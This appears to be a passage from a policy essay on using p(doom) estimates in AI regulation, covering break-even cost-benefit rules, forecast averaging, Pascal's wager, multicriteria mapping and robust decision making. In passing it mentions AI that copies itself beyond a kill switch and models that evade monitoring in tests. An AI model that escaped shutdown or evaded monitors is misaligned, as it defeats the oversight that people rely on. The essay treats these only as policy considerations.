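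Using a range instead of a single probability can also lead to poor choices. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. One loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Someone whose range for heads runs from 0% to 100% might refuse each bet, even though taking both guarantees a profit of £5. Defenders of ranges have found decision rules that forbid refusing both, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these rules lead to odd choices in other cases.

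A very wide range can also make learning impossible. Suppose new evidence is four times as likely to appear when AI is heading for disaster as when it isn't. That evidence would move Jan Leike's range of 10–90% to about 31–97%. It would not move a range of 0–100% at all, because no evidence can change a probability of 0% or 100%. If "nobody can know" means a range of 0–100%, it is a poor starting point for a government that hopes to find out more.

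### The break-even rule

It can be enough for a policymaker to know how high the probability of catastrophe would have to be to justify a policy. Then they may not have to choose between a single number and a range.

Call the loss from a catastrophe *L* and its probability *p*. A policy costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the probability. Without the policy, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the government pays *C* and faces an expected loss of (1 − *r*)*pL*. The policy is worth it if the saving, *rpL*, is greater than *C*, which means that

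*p* > *C*/(*rL*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose the loss is 1,000, in whatever unit the government uses, and the policy removes 10% of the risk. The table compares the break-even probability at three policy costs with four estimates from earlier in the debate: the superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI experts' 3%, Hubinger's minimum of 10% and Amodei's 25%. These estimates refer to different events and deadlines, so the table and the averages below combine them only as an illustration.

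| Cost of the policy | Break-even probability | Estimates that favour acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | All four |
| 5 | 5% | 10% and 25% |
| 50 | 50% | None |

At a cost of 0.1 or 50, people who have argued about p(doom) for years could vote the same way without resolving their disagreement. Neither a better estimate nor a complaint about false precision would change their votes, because even a range from 0.38% to 25% gives a clear answer at either cost.

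American agencies use the same reasoning when they can't put a price on a benefit, asking how large it would have to be to justify the cost. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required cameras that show drivers what is behind their cars. It expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, but could put a price on only $265 million to $396 million of the benefits. To justify the cost, the remaining benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child, would have to be worth between $150 million and $355 million. According to Sunstein, the department went ahead without formally doing this calculation.

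The method works when the limits of the uncertainty are enough to settle the choice. Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so nobody needs to know where in that range the benefits will fall. He thinks the method fails when the possible harm of a technology runs from nothing to human extinction, its possible benefits are also enormous, and nobody can assign probabilities to any of it.

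### When the estimates disagree about what to do

The policy that costs 5 is the difficult one because two of the four estimates are below its break-even probability of 5% and two are above it. An adviser might try to decide by averaging the four estimates.

The mean of the four estimates is 9.6%, which favours acting. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds for the four estimates are about 0.0038, 0.031, 0.11 and 0.33. Multiplying them together and taking the fourth root gives 0.046, which converts back to a probability of 4.4% and favours doing nothing.

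The mean suits a policymaker who thinks that one of the four forecasters is right but can't tell which. The geometric mean suits one who expects more evidence because, unlike the mean, it gives the same result whether the adviser averages before or after the forecasters update on shared evidence. If all four double their odds, the pooled odds double too.

Extreme views also affect the two methods differently. If the most sceptical forecaster switched from 0.38% to one in a million, the mean would only fall from 9.6% to 9.5%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 4.4% to 0.6%. A single confident sceptic could then defeat a policy that half the forecasters support. A confident pessimist could have a similar effect, since replacing the 25% with Yampolskiy's 99.99% would raise the mean to 28% and the geometric mean to 38%.

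The four estimates don't show which average to use, so an adviser who tells a minister that "experts put the risk at 9.6%" has recommended the policy by choosing a formula, perhaps without realising it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any average would help, since an average keeps any bias the forecasters share. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply pool researchers' guesses.

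### How much would the policy help?

The threshold depends on *r*, the share of the risk that the policy removes, as much as on cost. If the policy that costs 5 removes 2% of the risk instead of 10%, its break-even probability rises from 5% to 25%. The policy would then only just break even at Amodei's figure, and both averages would be far below the threshold.

None of the developers' estimates includes a value for *r*, and *r* may be harder to estimate than *p*. The effect of an American law on the risk depends on whether companies would obey it, whether developers in other countries would carry on anyway, and whether the safeguards it required would work on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

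The calculation depends on the product of *r* and *p*, which is the number of percentage points by which the policy lowers the risk. To be worthwhile, a policy that costs 5 against a loss of 1,000 has to lower the risk by at least half a point. By that test, someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks a law with those costs would make no difference should oppose it, while someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks the law would cut it to 0.2% should support it, because a fall of 0.8 points is above the threshold. Anyone who knew only their p(doom) estimates would probably guess wrong about which of them should support the law.

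People with the same p(doom) can also favor opposite policies. Suppose two researchers both say 10%. One expects a pause in AI development to lower the risk to 6%, and the other expects it to raise the risk to 12%, because less careful developers would catch up.

Many estimates don't specify which policies they assume. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the problem with asteroids. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, so the chance of extinction is lower than the chance of a collision course. The lower figure is not a reason to scrap the deflection programme, because it is low partly because of the programme. Likewise, if an AI researcher gives a low p(doom) because they expect strict laws, their estimate is not a reason to vote against those laws.

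A legislature could use probabilities of AI catastrophe to compare the risk under one law with the risk under another, or under the laws it already has. The commenter concluded that these probabilities are useless because AI has no baseline. Analysts can at least estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody acts, whereas AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. But a legislature can compare laws without that baseline. Although the answers would still be guesses, forecasters could give a probability under each law, just as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress.

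### Who pays, and what else was on the table?

The rule adds up all the costs, no matter who bears them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. The people and companies that use these models would lose them, while everyone would benefit from any reduction in risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs an especially good explanation for costs that fall so unevenly. A law that spread the same cost over all taxpayers would have the same break-even probability but might be much easier to defend.

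Cost-benefit analysts know about this problem. A presidential order lets American agencies consider fairness and human dignity even when they can't put a price on them. Sunstein imagines learning that people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year to use public toilets without help. He thinks such a figure should not be decisive when the aim is equal opportunity.

The break-even rule also compares a policy only with doing nothing. At a risk of 10%, the policy that costs 5 and removes a tenth of the risk has an expected benefit of 10, so it passes with 5 to spare. If a simpler law would cost 1 and remove 8% of the risk, its expected benefit would be 8, leaving 7 to spare. The bigger law costs 4 more than the simpler one but adds only 2 in expected benefit. A minister who saw only the bigger law would correctly conclude that it was better than nothing and choose it, even though the simpler law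 was better.

Saltelli and Giampietro (2017), in *What is wrong with evidence based policy*, think this happens often. They argue that analysts usually use risk and cost-benefit analysis to find the best option within one framing of the problem, and that more detailed analysis draws more attention away from other framings. Stirling's joke about road maps with only one road makes a similar point. A longer list of options would fix the minister's mistake, but it wouldn't help people who disagree about what the problem is. Somebody who worries mainly about the concentration of power in a few AI companies may object to a licensing law that favours those companies, whatever its effect on the risk of extinction.

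### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God is very unlikely to exist, because an eternity in heaven or hell outweighs anything they could lose by believing. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning behind some arguments that if extinction from AI is bad enough, almost any probability of it justifies almost any precaution.

For the policy that costs 50, raising the loss in the formula from 1,000 to a million lowers the break-even probability from 50% to 0.05%. None of the four estimates justified the policy before, and now all of them do, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. If the loss is infinite, the break-even probability is zero.

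An infinite loss makes the calculation useless, though, because both options can carry some chance of it. A ban on superintelligence might have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, for instance if it kept the world from building an AI that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Banning superintelligence and allowing it would then both have an infinite expected loss, and the rule couldn't be used to choose between them. Savage's theory avoids this problem because his axioms imply a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

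A very large finite loss is harder to dismiss. In 2014 American agencies valued a life at about $9 million, partly on evidence that people will pay about $90 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death. At that rate, eight billion lives are worth $72 quadrillion. A policy that cost $1 trillion and removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.014%, or one in 7,200. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 27 times that threshold.

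But this uses the $9 million figure for something it doesn't measure. The figure comes from what individuals pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and nobody could pay $72 quadrillion, which is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year.

Counting lives avoids putting a price on them, but precautions can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a policy delayed advanced AI by a year, and with it new medicines that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, or six million. If the policy also cut the risk of losing all eight billion people by a tenth, it would break even at a risk of 0.75%. It would be worthwhile at the AI experts' estimate of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. So the probability can matter even when the loss is everyone alive, provided that the analyst counts what is lost by taking the precaution.

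This is also the main weakness of the worst-case rule, which tells a government to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule's appeal for AI is that it needs no probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made most sense when the chooser doesn't know the probabilities, cares little about the gains that caution would give up, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. Many people would say that AI meets the first and third conditions. Sunstein doubts that it meets the second, because eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

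The comparison with Pascal fits some AI estimates much better than others. No one can distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero, so a policy that depends on it has almost no basis. A 10% chance is much higher than the chance of a house fire, which people insure against without needing Pascal's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would have drastic implications for policy. They dispute the evidence for the 1% figure, and the comparison with Pascal adds little to that objection.

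Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that leaving out catastrophes because nobody can quantify their probability can also seriously skew an analysis. He gives runaway AI as an example.

### Questions to ask about a number

A policymaker who hears that the risk is 10% could ask:

1. What is the break-even probability for this policy? If every serious estimate is on the same side of it, there is no need for a better estimate.
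2. If the estimates fall on both sides, does the answer change with the method of averaging? If it does, the decision depends on how cautious the government wants to be, and ministers should say so.
3. By how many percentage points would this policy change the risk, and what is the evidence for that?
4. Does the 10% assume that governments will act, or that they won't?
5. Who would pay, and would a cheaper policy achieve nearly as much?
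6. Does the case depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss? If so, would it survive if the probability were ten times smaller, or if the calculation included the lives that the policy might cost?

In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want a "kill switch", which is probably a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so even a probability of 0.38% might be enough to justify it. But the switch might not work on an AI that had already copied itself to other computers. The permanent ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose would mean giving up whatever good superintelligence might do, and it might push development into countries without a ban. People who agreed on p(doom) could still disagree about both effects, and so about the ban.

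## What would advice that keeps policy options open look like for AI?

An adviser can show legislators who disagree about a ban what follows from each side's assumptions, without telling them who is right. Stirling calls such advice plural, because it sets out several reasonable conclusions, and conditional, because it explains what each one depends on. Stirling also argues for it in cases of ignorance, where a government can't calculate the risk of a danger that nobody has thought of, but can still prefer policies that it can change later.

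### Why technologies are hard to abandon

Stirling (2012) argues in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that innovation can branch in many directions, and that choosing one makes the others harder to return to. Companies build factories and train workers for the chosen technology, while its rivals lose funding and expertise. His examples of this "lock-in" include the QWERTY keyboard, VHS video and the light-water reactor, which most nuclear power stations use.

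The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard example because they found little good evidence that rival layouts were faster. But lock-in can cause harm even when the chosen technology was the best option at the time. If a country had built only one kind of reactor and then discovered a fault in the design, it would have no other design ready.

Stirling therefore wants advisers to ask how far people could reverse a technology's effects, how flexible the industries and institutions behind it are, and whether pursuing several approaches at once would be wise. The answers can differ a lot between two ways of doing the same thing. An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Stirling also lists "highly centralised AI or distributed digital infrastructures" as a choice of direction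 that evidence alone can't settle.

Diversity has a drawback for AI that it doesn't have for keyboards. If every company that builds superintelligence has an independent 1% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one of ten companies does is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Funding ten different ways to control AI carries much less of this danger than encouraging ten companies to race, though both count as diversity.

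### Opening up and closing down

Stirling (2008), in *"Opening up" and "closing down"*, named two effects that advice can have on a debate. Advice closes it down by pointing to a single answer, which gives a minister a clear justification for acting. Advice opens it up by showing how the answer changes with the question, the assumptions or the people consulted. Stirling writes elsewhere that closing down is "not intrinsically bad", since governments have to make decisions, but he objects to hidden pressure to do it too early.

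Gathering more information doesn't necessarily open up a debate. *Designing indicators for opening up evaluation* (Ràfols and Stirling, 2021) gives the example of the European Innovation Scoreboard, which in 2017 combined 27 indicators into one score per country. Denmark and Germany had similar scores, but a simple chart of the separate results made it obvious that they had quite different strengths.

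Opening up doesn't always require more data, either. Ràfols, Stirling and colleagues compared the publications of three university units that study innovation with those of three business schools, measuring quality by a journal ranking and by citations adjusted in different ways. The results differed strikingly from one measure to another, so a university that looked at only one would have chosen a definition of quality without knowing it.

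The Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasts reduce the question to a single answer in the headline median, but they also include the four models' separate estimates, which show a range of possible answers.

Words, like numbers, can close down a debate. Stirling recalls committees on toxic substances that spent hours negotiating a single interpretation when recording why members disagreed would have been more accurate. Similarly, Sherman Kent's colleagues agreed on the phrase "a serious possibility" while having very different odds in mind.

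### How multicriteria mapping works

Stirling's main tool for opening up a decision is multicriteria mapping, a structured interview of two to three hours. Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, describe five steps:

1. **Options.** The researchers define a core set of options that everyone must assess, and participants can add their own.
2. **Criteria.** Participants decide what makes an option good or bad, such as its cost or its effect on health. They can also set a principle, which rules out any option that breaks it, however well that option does otherwise.
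3. **Scores.** Participants give each option two scores on each criterion, one pessimistic and one optimistic, and explain the conditions behind them.
4. **Weights.** Participants say how much each criterion matters.
5. **Rankings.** Software combines the scores and weights. Participants check whether the result reflects their view, and can go back and change anything.

The researchers then group similar participants and show how each group ranks the options. They can calculate an overall average, but the manual warns that using the method only for this would close down the debate. It says the participants' reasons are at least as important as their numbers.

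Suppose three people assess four AI policies. A safety researcher puts the chance of extinction at 25%, a civil servant at 3% and a software entrepreneur at 0.1%. The policies are no new rules, a duty to disclose test results and report incidents, licences for building the most capable models, and a ban on superintelligence like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. The three agree on two criteria and on the illustrative scores below. Each pair gives the pessimistic score first, and 100 is best.

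| Policy | Preventing catastrophe | Keeping AI's benefits |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0–30 | 80–100 |
| Disclosure | 20–50 | 75–95 |
| Licensing | 30–75 | 40–80 |
| Ban | 20–100 | 0–30 |

The ban has the widest range for preventing catastrophe because it might cover the whole world or merely push development into other countries.

The entrepreneur gives preventing catastrophe only 10% of the weight because he sees hardly any risk for a policy to remove. The civil servant gives it 50% and the researcher 80%. The researcher's pessimistic result for licensing is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32, and her optimistic result is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 80 = 76. The table gives all the results, rounded to whole numbers.

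| Policy | Researcher | Civil servant | Entrepreneur |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 16–44 | 40–65 | 72–93 |
| Disclosure | 31–59 | 48–73 | 70–91 |
| Licensing | 32–76 | 35–78 | 39–80 |
| Ban | 16–86 | 10–65 | 2–37 |

The researcher would choose the ban if she expected it to work worldwide, but on pessimistic assumptions it does no better than no new rules. Evidence about whether other countries would join might change her choice more than a better estimate of p(doom). The civil servant prefers licensing on optimistic assumptions and disclosure on pessimistic ones. The entrepreneur prefers no new rules but scores disclosure only two points lower.

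If an adviser took the midpoint of each range and averaged the three people's results, disclosure would score highest, with 62 points. That might be a reasonable compromise, but a minister who saw only the average wouldn't know that the ban could be the researcher's best option and is always the entrepreneur's worst. If the researcher also held as a principle that nobody may build superintelligence without permission, she would have to reject both disclosure and the option of no new rules, and the compromise would fail.

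Mapping doesn't avoid the problem of estimating the risk, because the participants' weights depend on their beliefs about extinction. A wild guess can still enter the calculation as a weight instead of a probability, but a reader can see where the guess entered and try a different one. The STEPS Centre, a research centre that promotes the method, warns that using it superficially, with quickly collected numbers, can mislead.

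### GM crops and interest rates

Stirling has tried the method on genetically modified (GM) crops, another technology that divided experts. In 1999 the consumer goods company Unilever paid for him and his colleagues to interview leading science advisers about the crops. *A novel approach to the appraisal of technological risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) compared GM and non-GM ways of growing oilseed rape. It concluded that the method was feasible and offered "modest insights" for policymakers. Mayer worked for GeneWatch UK, a group that scrutinises genetic technology, so the project had links to both industry and its watchdogs.

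British civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" in practical policymaking. But when he finally presented them to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she welcomed having the different perspectives laid out for each option. He concluded that some of the people around her were the obstacle.

In 2003 Stirling sat on the government's scientific review of GM crops, which openly discussed gaps in knowledge and differing views. Someone described the outcome as "neither a red nor a green light". Stirling thinks the format helped supporters and critics of GM work together, because neither side had to win. Some people disliked it, and the committee's minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career. By 2010 the government had not held another review like it.

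These stories come from Stirling, who was promoting the method and took part in the events. They show that one minister liked plural advice, but not that it led to better decisions. A critic could also object that advice without a clear yes or no lets ministers do whatever they want. Stirling would reply that they do so anyway, and that plural advice makes it harder for them to blame the science.

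Stirling's best example of plural advice in regular use is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates. He points out that its reports explain the members' contrasting recommendations and the reasons for them. In August 2025, four of the nine members wanted to cut the rate by a quarter of a point, four wanted no change and one wanted a half-point cut. In a second vote, the committee chose the quarter-point cut by five votes to four. Borrowers got a definite rate, and because the committee published the split, anyone could see how close the decision had been.

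The committee can correct a mistake at its next meeting, a few weeks later, and can compare its members' forecasts with actual inflation, advantages that an AI committee would lack.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support. The 2026 edition describes a wide range of expert opinion on whether people could lose control of AI, without combining it into a single probability. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. The report is plural by Stirling's standard, but it is less useful for a decision than the Bank's reports, because it recommends no policies and doesn't show which expert holds which view or what each would do.

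### Testing policies in many futures

Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, comes closer to a recommendation. Analysts simulate each policy in thousands of possible futures, without first asking which future is most likely, and look for policies that do tolerably well in most of them. Then they identify the conditions in which a promising policy fails and try to fix it. Water planners on the Colorado River have used the method to find which combinations of drought and demand would make their plans fail.

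Analysts often measure a policy's failure by its regret, the gap between its result and that of the best available policy in the same future. A small example with six futures shows how this works. As in the break-even rule, extinction is a loss of 1,000. The other figures are again illustrative:

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed if other countries do the same | Share removed if they don't |
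|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Disclosure | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| Licensing | 10 | 30% | 10% |
| Ban | 60 | 80% | 10% |

If the risk is 25% and other countries join in, having no new rules leaves an expected loss of 250. The ban costs 60 and leaves an expected loss of 50, for a total of 110. This is the lowest total of the four policies, so the regret of having no new rules is 250 − 110 = 140. The table gives the regret for every policy, rounded to whole numbers.

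| Chance of extinction | Do other countries join? | No new rules | Disclosure | Licensing | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Yes | 0 | 1 | 10 | 59 |
| 0.1% | No | 0 | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 3% | Yes | 2 | 0 | 3 | 38 |
| 3% | No | 1 | 0 | 8 | 58 |
| 25% | Yes | 140 | 116 | 75 | 0 |
| 25% | No | 15 | 4 | 0 | 50 |

If a government can tolerate a regret of up to 10, disclosure and licensing are each acceptable in five of the six futures, adding no new rules in four, and the ban in one. If it can tolerate only 5, disclosure is still acceptable in five futures, but licensing is acceptable in two.

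However, disclosure fails only in the future where a ban would do the most good. Disclosure's regret there is 116, as bad as adding nearly 12 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Counting futures also gives each one equal weight, much as if they were equally likely. An analyst who added ten more low-risk futures would make having no new rules look safer without learning anything about AI.

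Supporters of the method can answer that the count is only a starting point, and that the failures show how to improve a policy. A government could require disclosure now and pass a stricter law that takes effect if, for example, models start to evade monitoring in agreed tests. It could also begin talks with other countries, since the ban is of little use unless they join. This plan would do better than disclosure alone in the dangerous future, as long as the warning came before the catastrophe.

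Narayanan and Kapoor also look for policies that suit a range of estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they recommend measures that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and want governments to respond faster to new evidence. One reader commented that the measures should also help on balance if the risk is high.

Disclosure could pass both tests. At a risk of 0.1%, it costs 1 and removes at most 0.1 of expected loss, so it would need other benefits to justify it, perhaps helping companies stop break-ins like the attack on Hugging Face. At a risk of 25%, it cuts the expected loss from 250 to 226 if other countries join in. But anyone who believes the 25% would still find a loss of 226 intolerable, so a search for measures that everybody can accept may produce only measures that the most worried people consider trivial.

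### When every choice closes something

Extinction would end every option people have, so Stirling's preference for reversible choices might seem to favour a ban whatever the probability. This is a serious objection to advice that keeps several policies open, because one of them may kill everyone.

But a ban also has effects that nobody can undo. A legislature could repeal even a ban that the law called permanent, but repeal would not bring back people who had died waiting for a medicine that AI would have discovered. Enforcing the ban might require close surveillance of computing, and a government might keep its surveillance powers after the ban ended.

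Waiting also affects which options stay open, because without new rules the developers choose the direction themselves. While legislators deliberate, companies release models that customers come to depend on, and the companies grow richer and harder to regulate.

Every option closes off something, so a government can't use reversibility in place of an estimate of the risk. It still has to compare a fairly certain, partly reversible loss with an uncertain, irreversible one. If it counts only the second, it repeats the reasoning of Pascal's wager, in which a large enough possible loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is.

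Reversibility is more useful for choosing between versions of the same policy. A ban that expires after five years unless legislators renew it keeps more options open than a permanent one. A company that offers a model only through its own servers for a year before letting people download it can withdraw it during that year if something goes wrong. But developers could stockpile chips and ideas during a temporary ban, and progress might jump when it ended. Larsen and colleagues see the same danger in limits on perplexity.

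### Deadlines and delay

Keeping options open is worthwhile only if the government might learn something before it has to choose. Suppose ministers think a 25% risk and a 0.1% risk are equally likely, and expect other countries to follow their lead. If they had to choose now, the ban would be best on the illustrative figures above, with an average expected loss of about 85. If they could first learn from a study which risk figure was right, they would choose the ban at 25% and no new rules at 0.1%, and the average expected loss would fall by about 30, to about 55. They should therefore wait for the study unless waiting adds more than about three percentage points to the chance of extinction.

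That overstates the case for waiting, because no study is likely to settle the question. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament hardly changed their estimates after four months of argument. Research on a narrower question, such as whether monitors can catch a model that is trying to hide something, might produce an answer in time, but it would resolve only part of the uncertainty.

A small team could gather plural advice in a few weeks, since interviewing 20 people for three hours each takes 60 hours. Larger exercises take much longer. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* describes a study of obesity policy that took 27 researchers from 2003 to 2006 and covered more than 180 people in nine countries. Even a few weeks would be too slow for an alarm like the one after Coxon's resignation, when members of Congress were demanding action within days, so advisers would need to prepare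 the map in advance and update it as evidence came in.

Ràfols and Stirling argue that opening up can even save time, because trying to impose a single measure that ignores important issues provokes long controversies. This is plausible for GM crops, which people argued about for decades, but it is less reassuring for AI, where a decision made two years late might be worthless.

Companies that want to avoid regulation have often found disagreement useful. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". An AI company could similarly demand that a committee hear one more perspective or add one more criterion. Campaigners for a ban could also exploit the process by insisting that every report give their worst case as much space as better-supported views. Stirling concedes that plural methods aren't immune to political pressure, but thinks they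 make that pressure easier to see.

Seeing the pressure may not be enough to stop it. A committee could require supporters of each view to state their assumptions and say what evidence would change their minds, which is harder for someone who only wants delay. It could also vote on a fixed date, as the Bank of England's committee does. The legislature would need to decide beforehand what happens if the vote settles nothing. A company that opposes regulation gains from every month of disagreement if the law stays as it is in the meantime. Requiring the company to have a licence until the committee reaches a decision would give it a reason to produce evidence quickly, though its opponents would then have a reason to delay.
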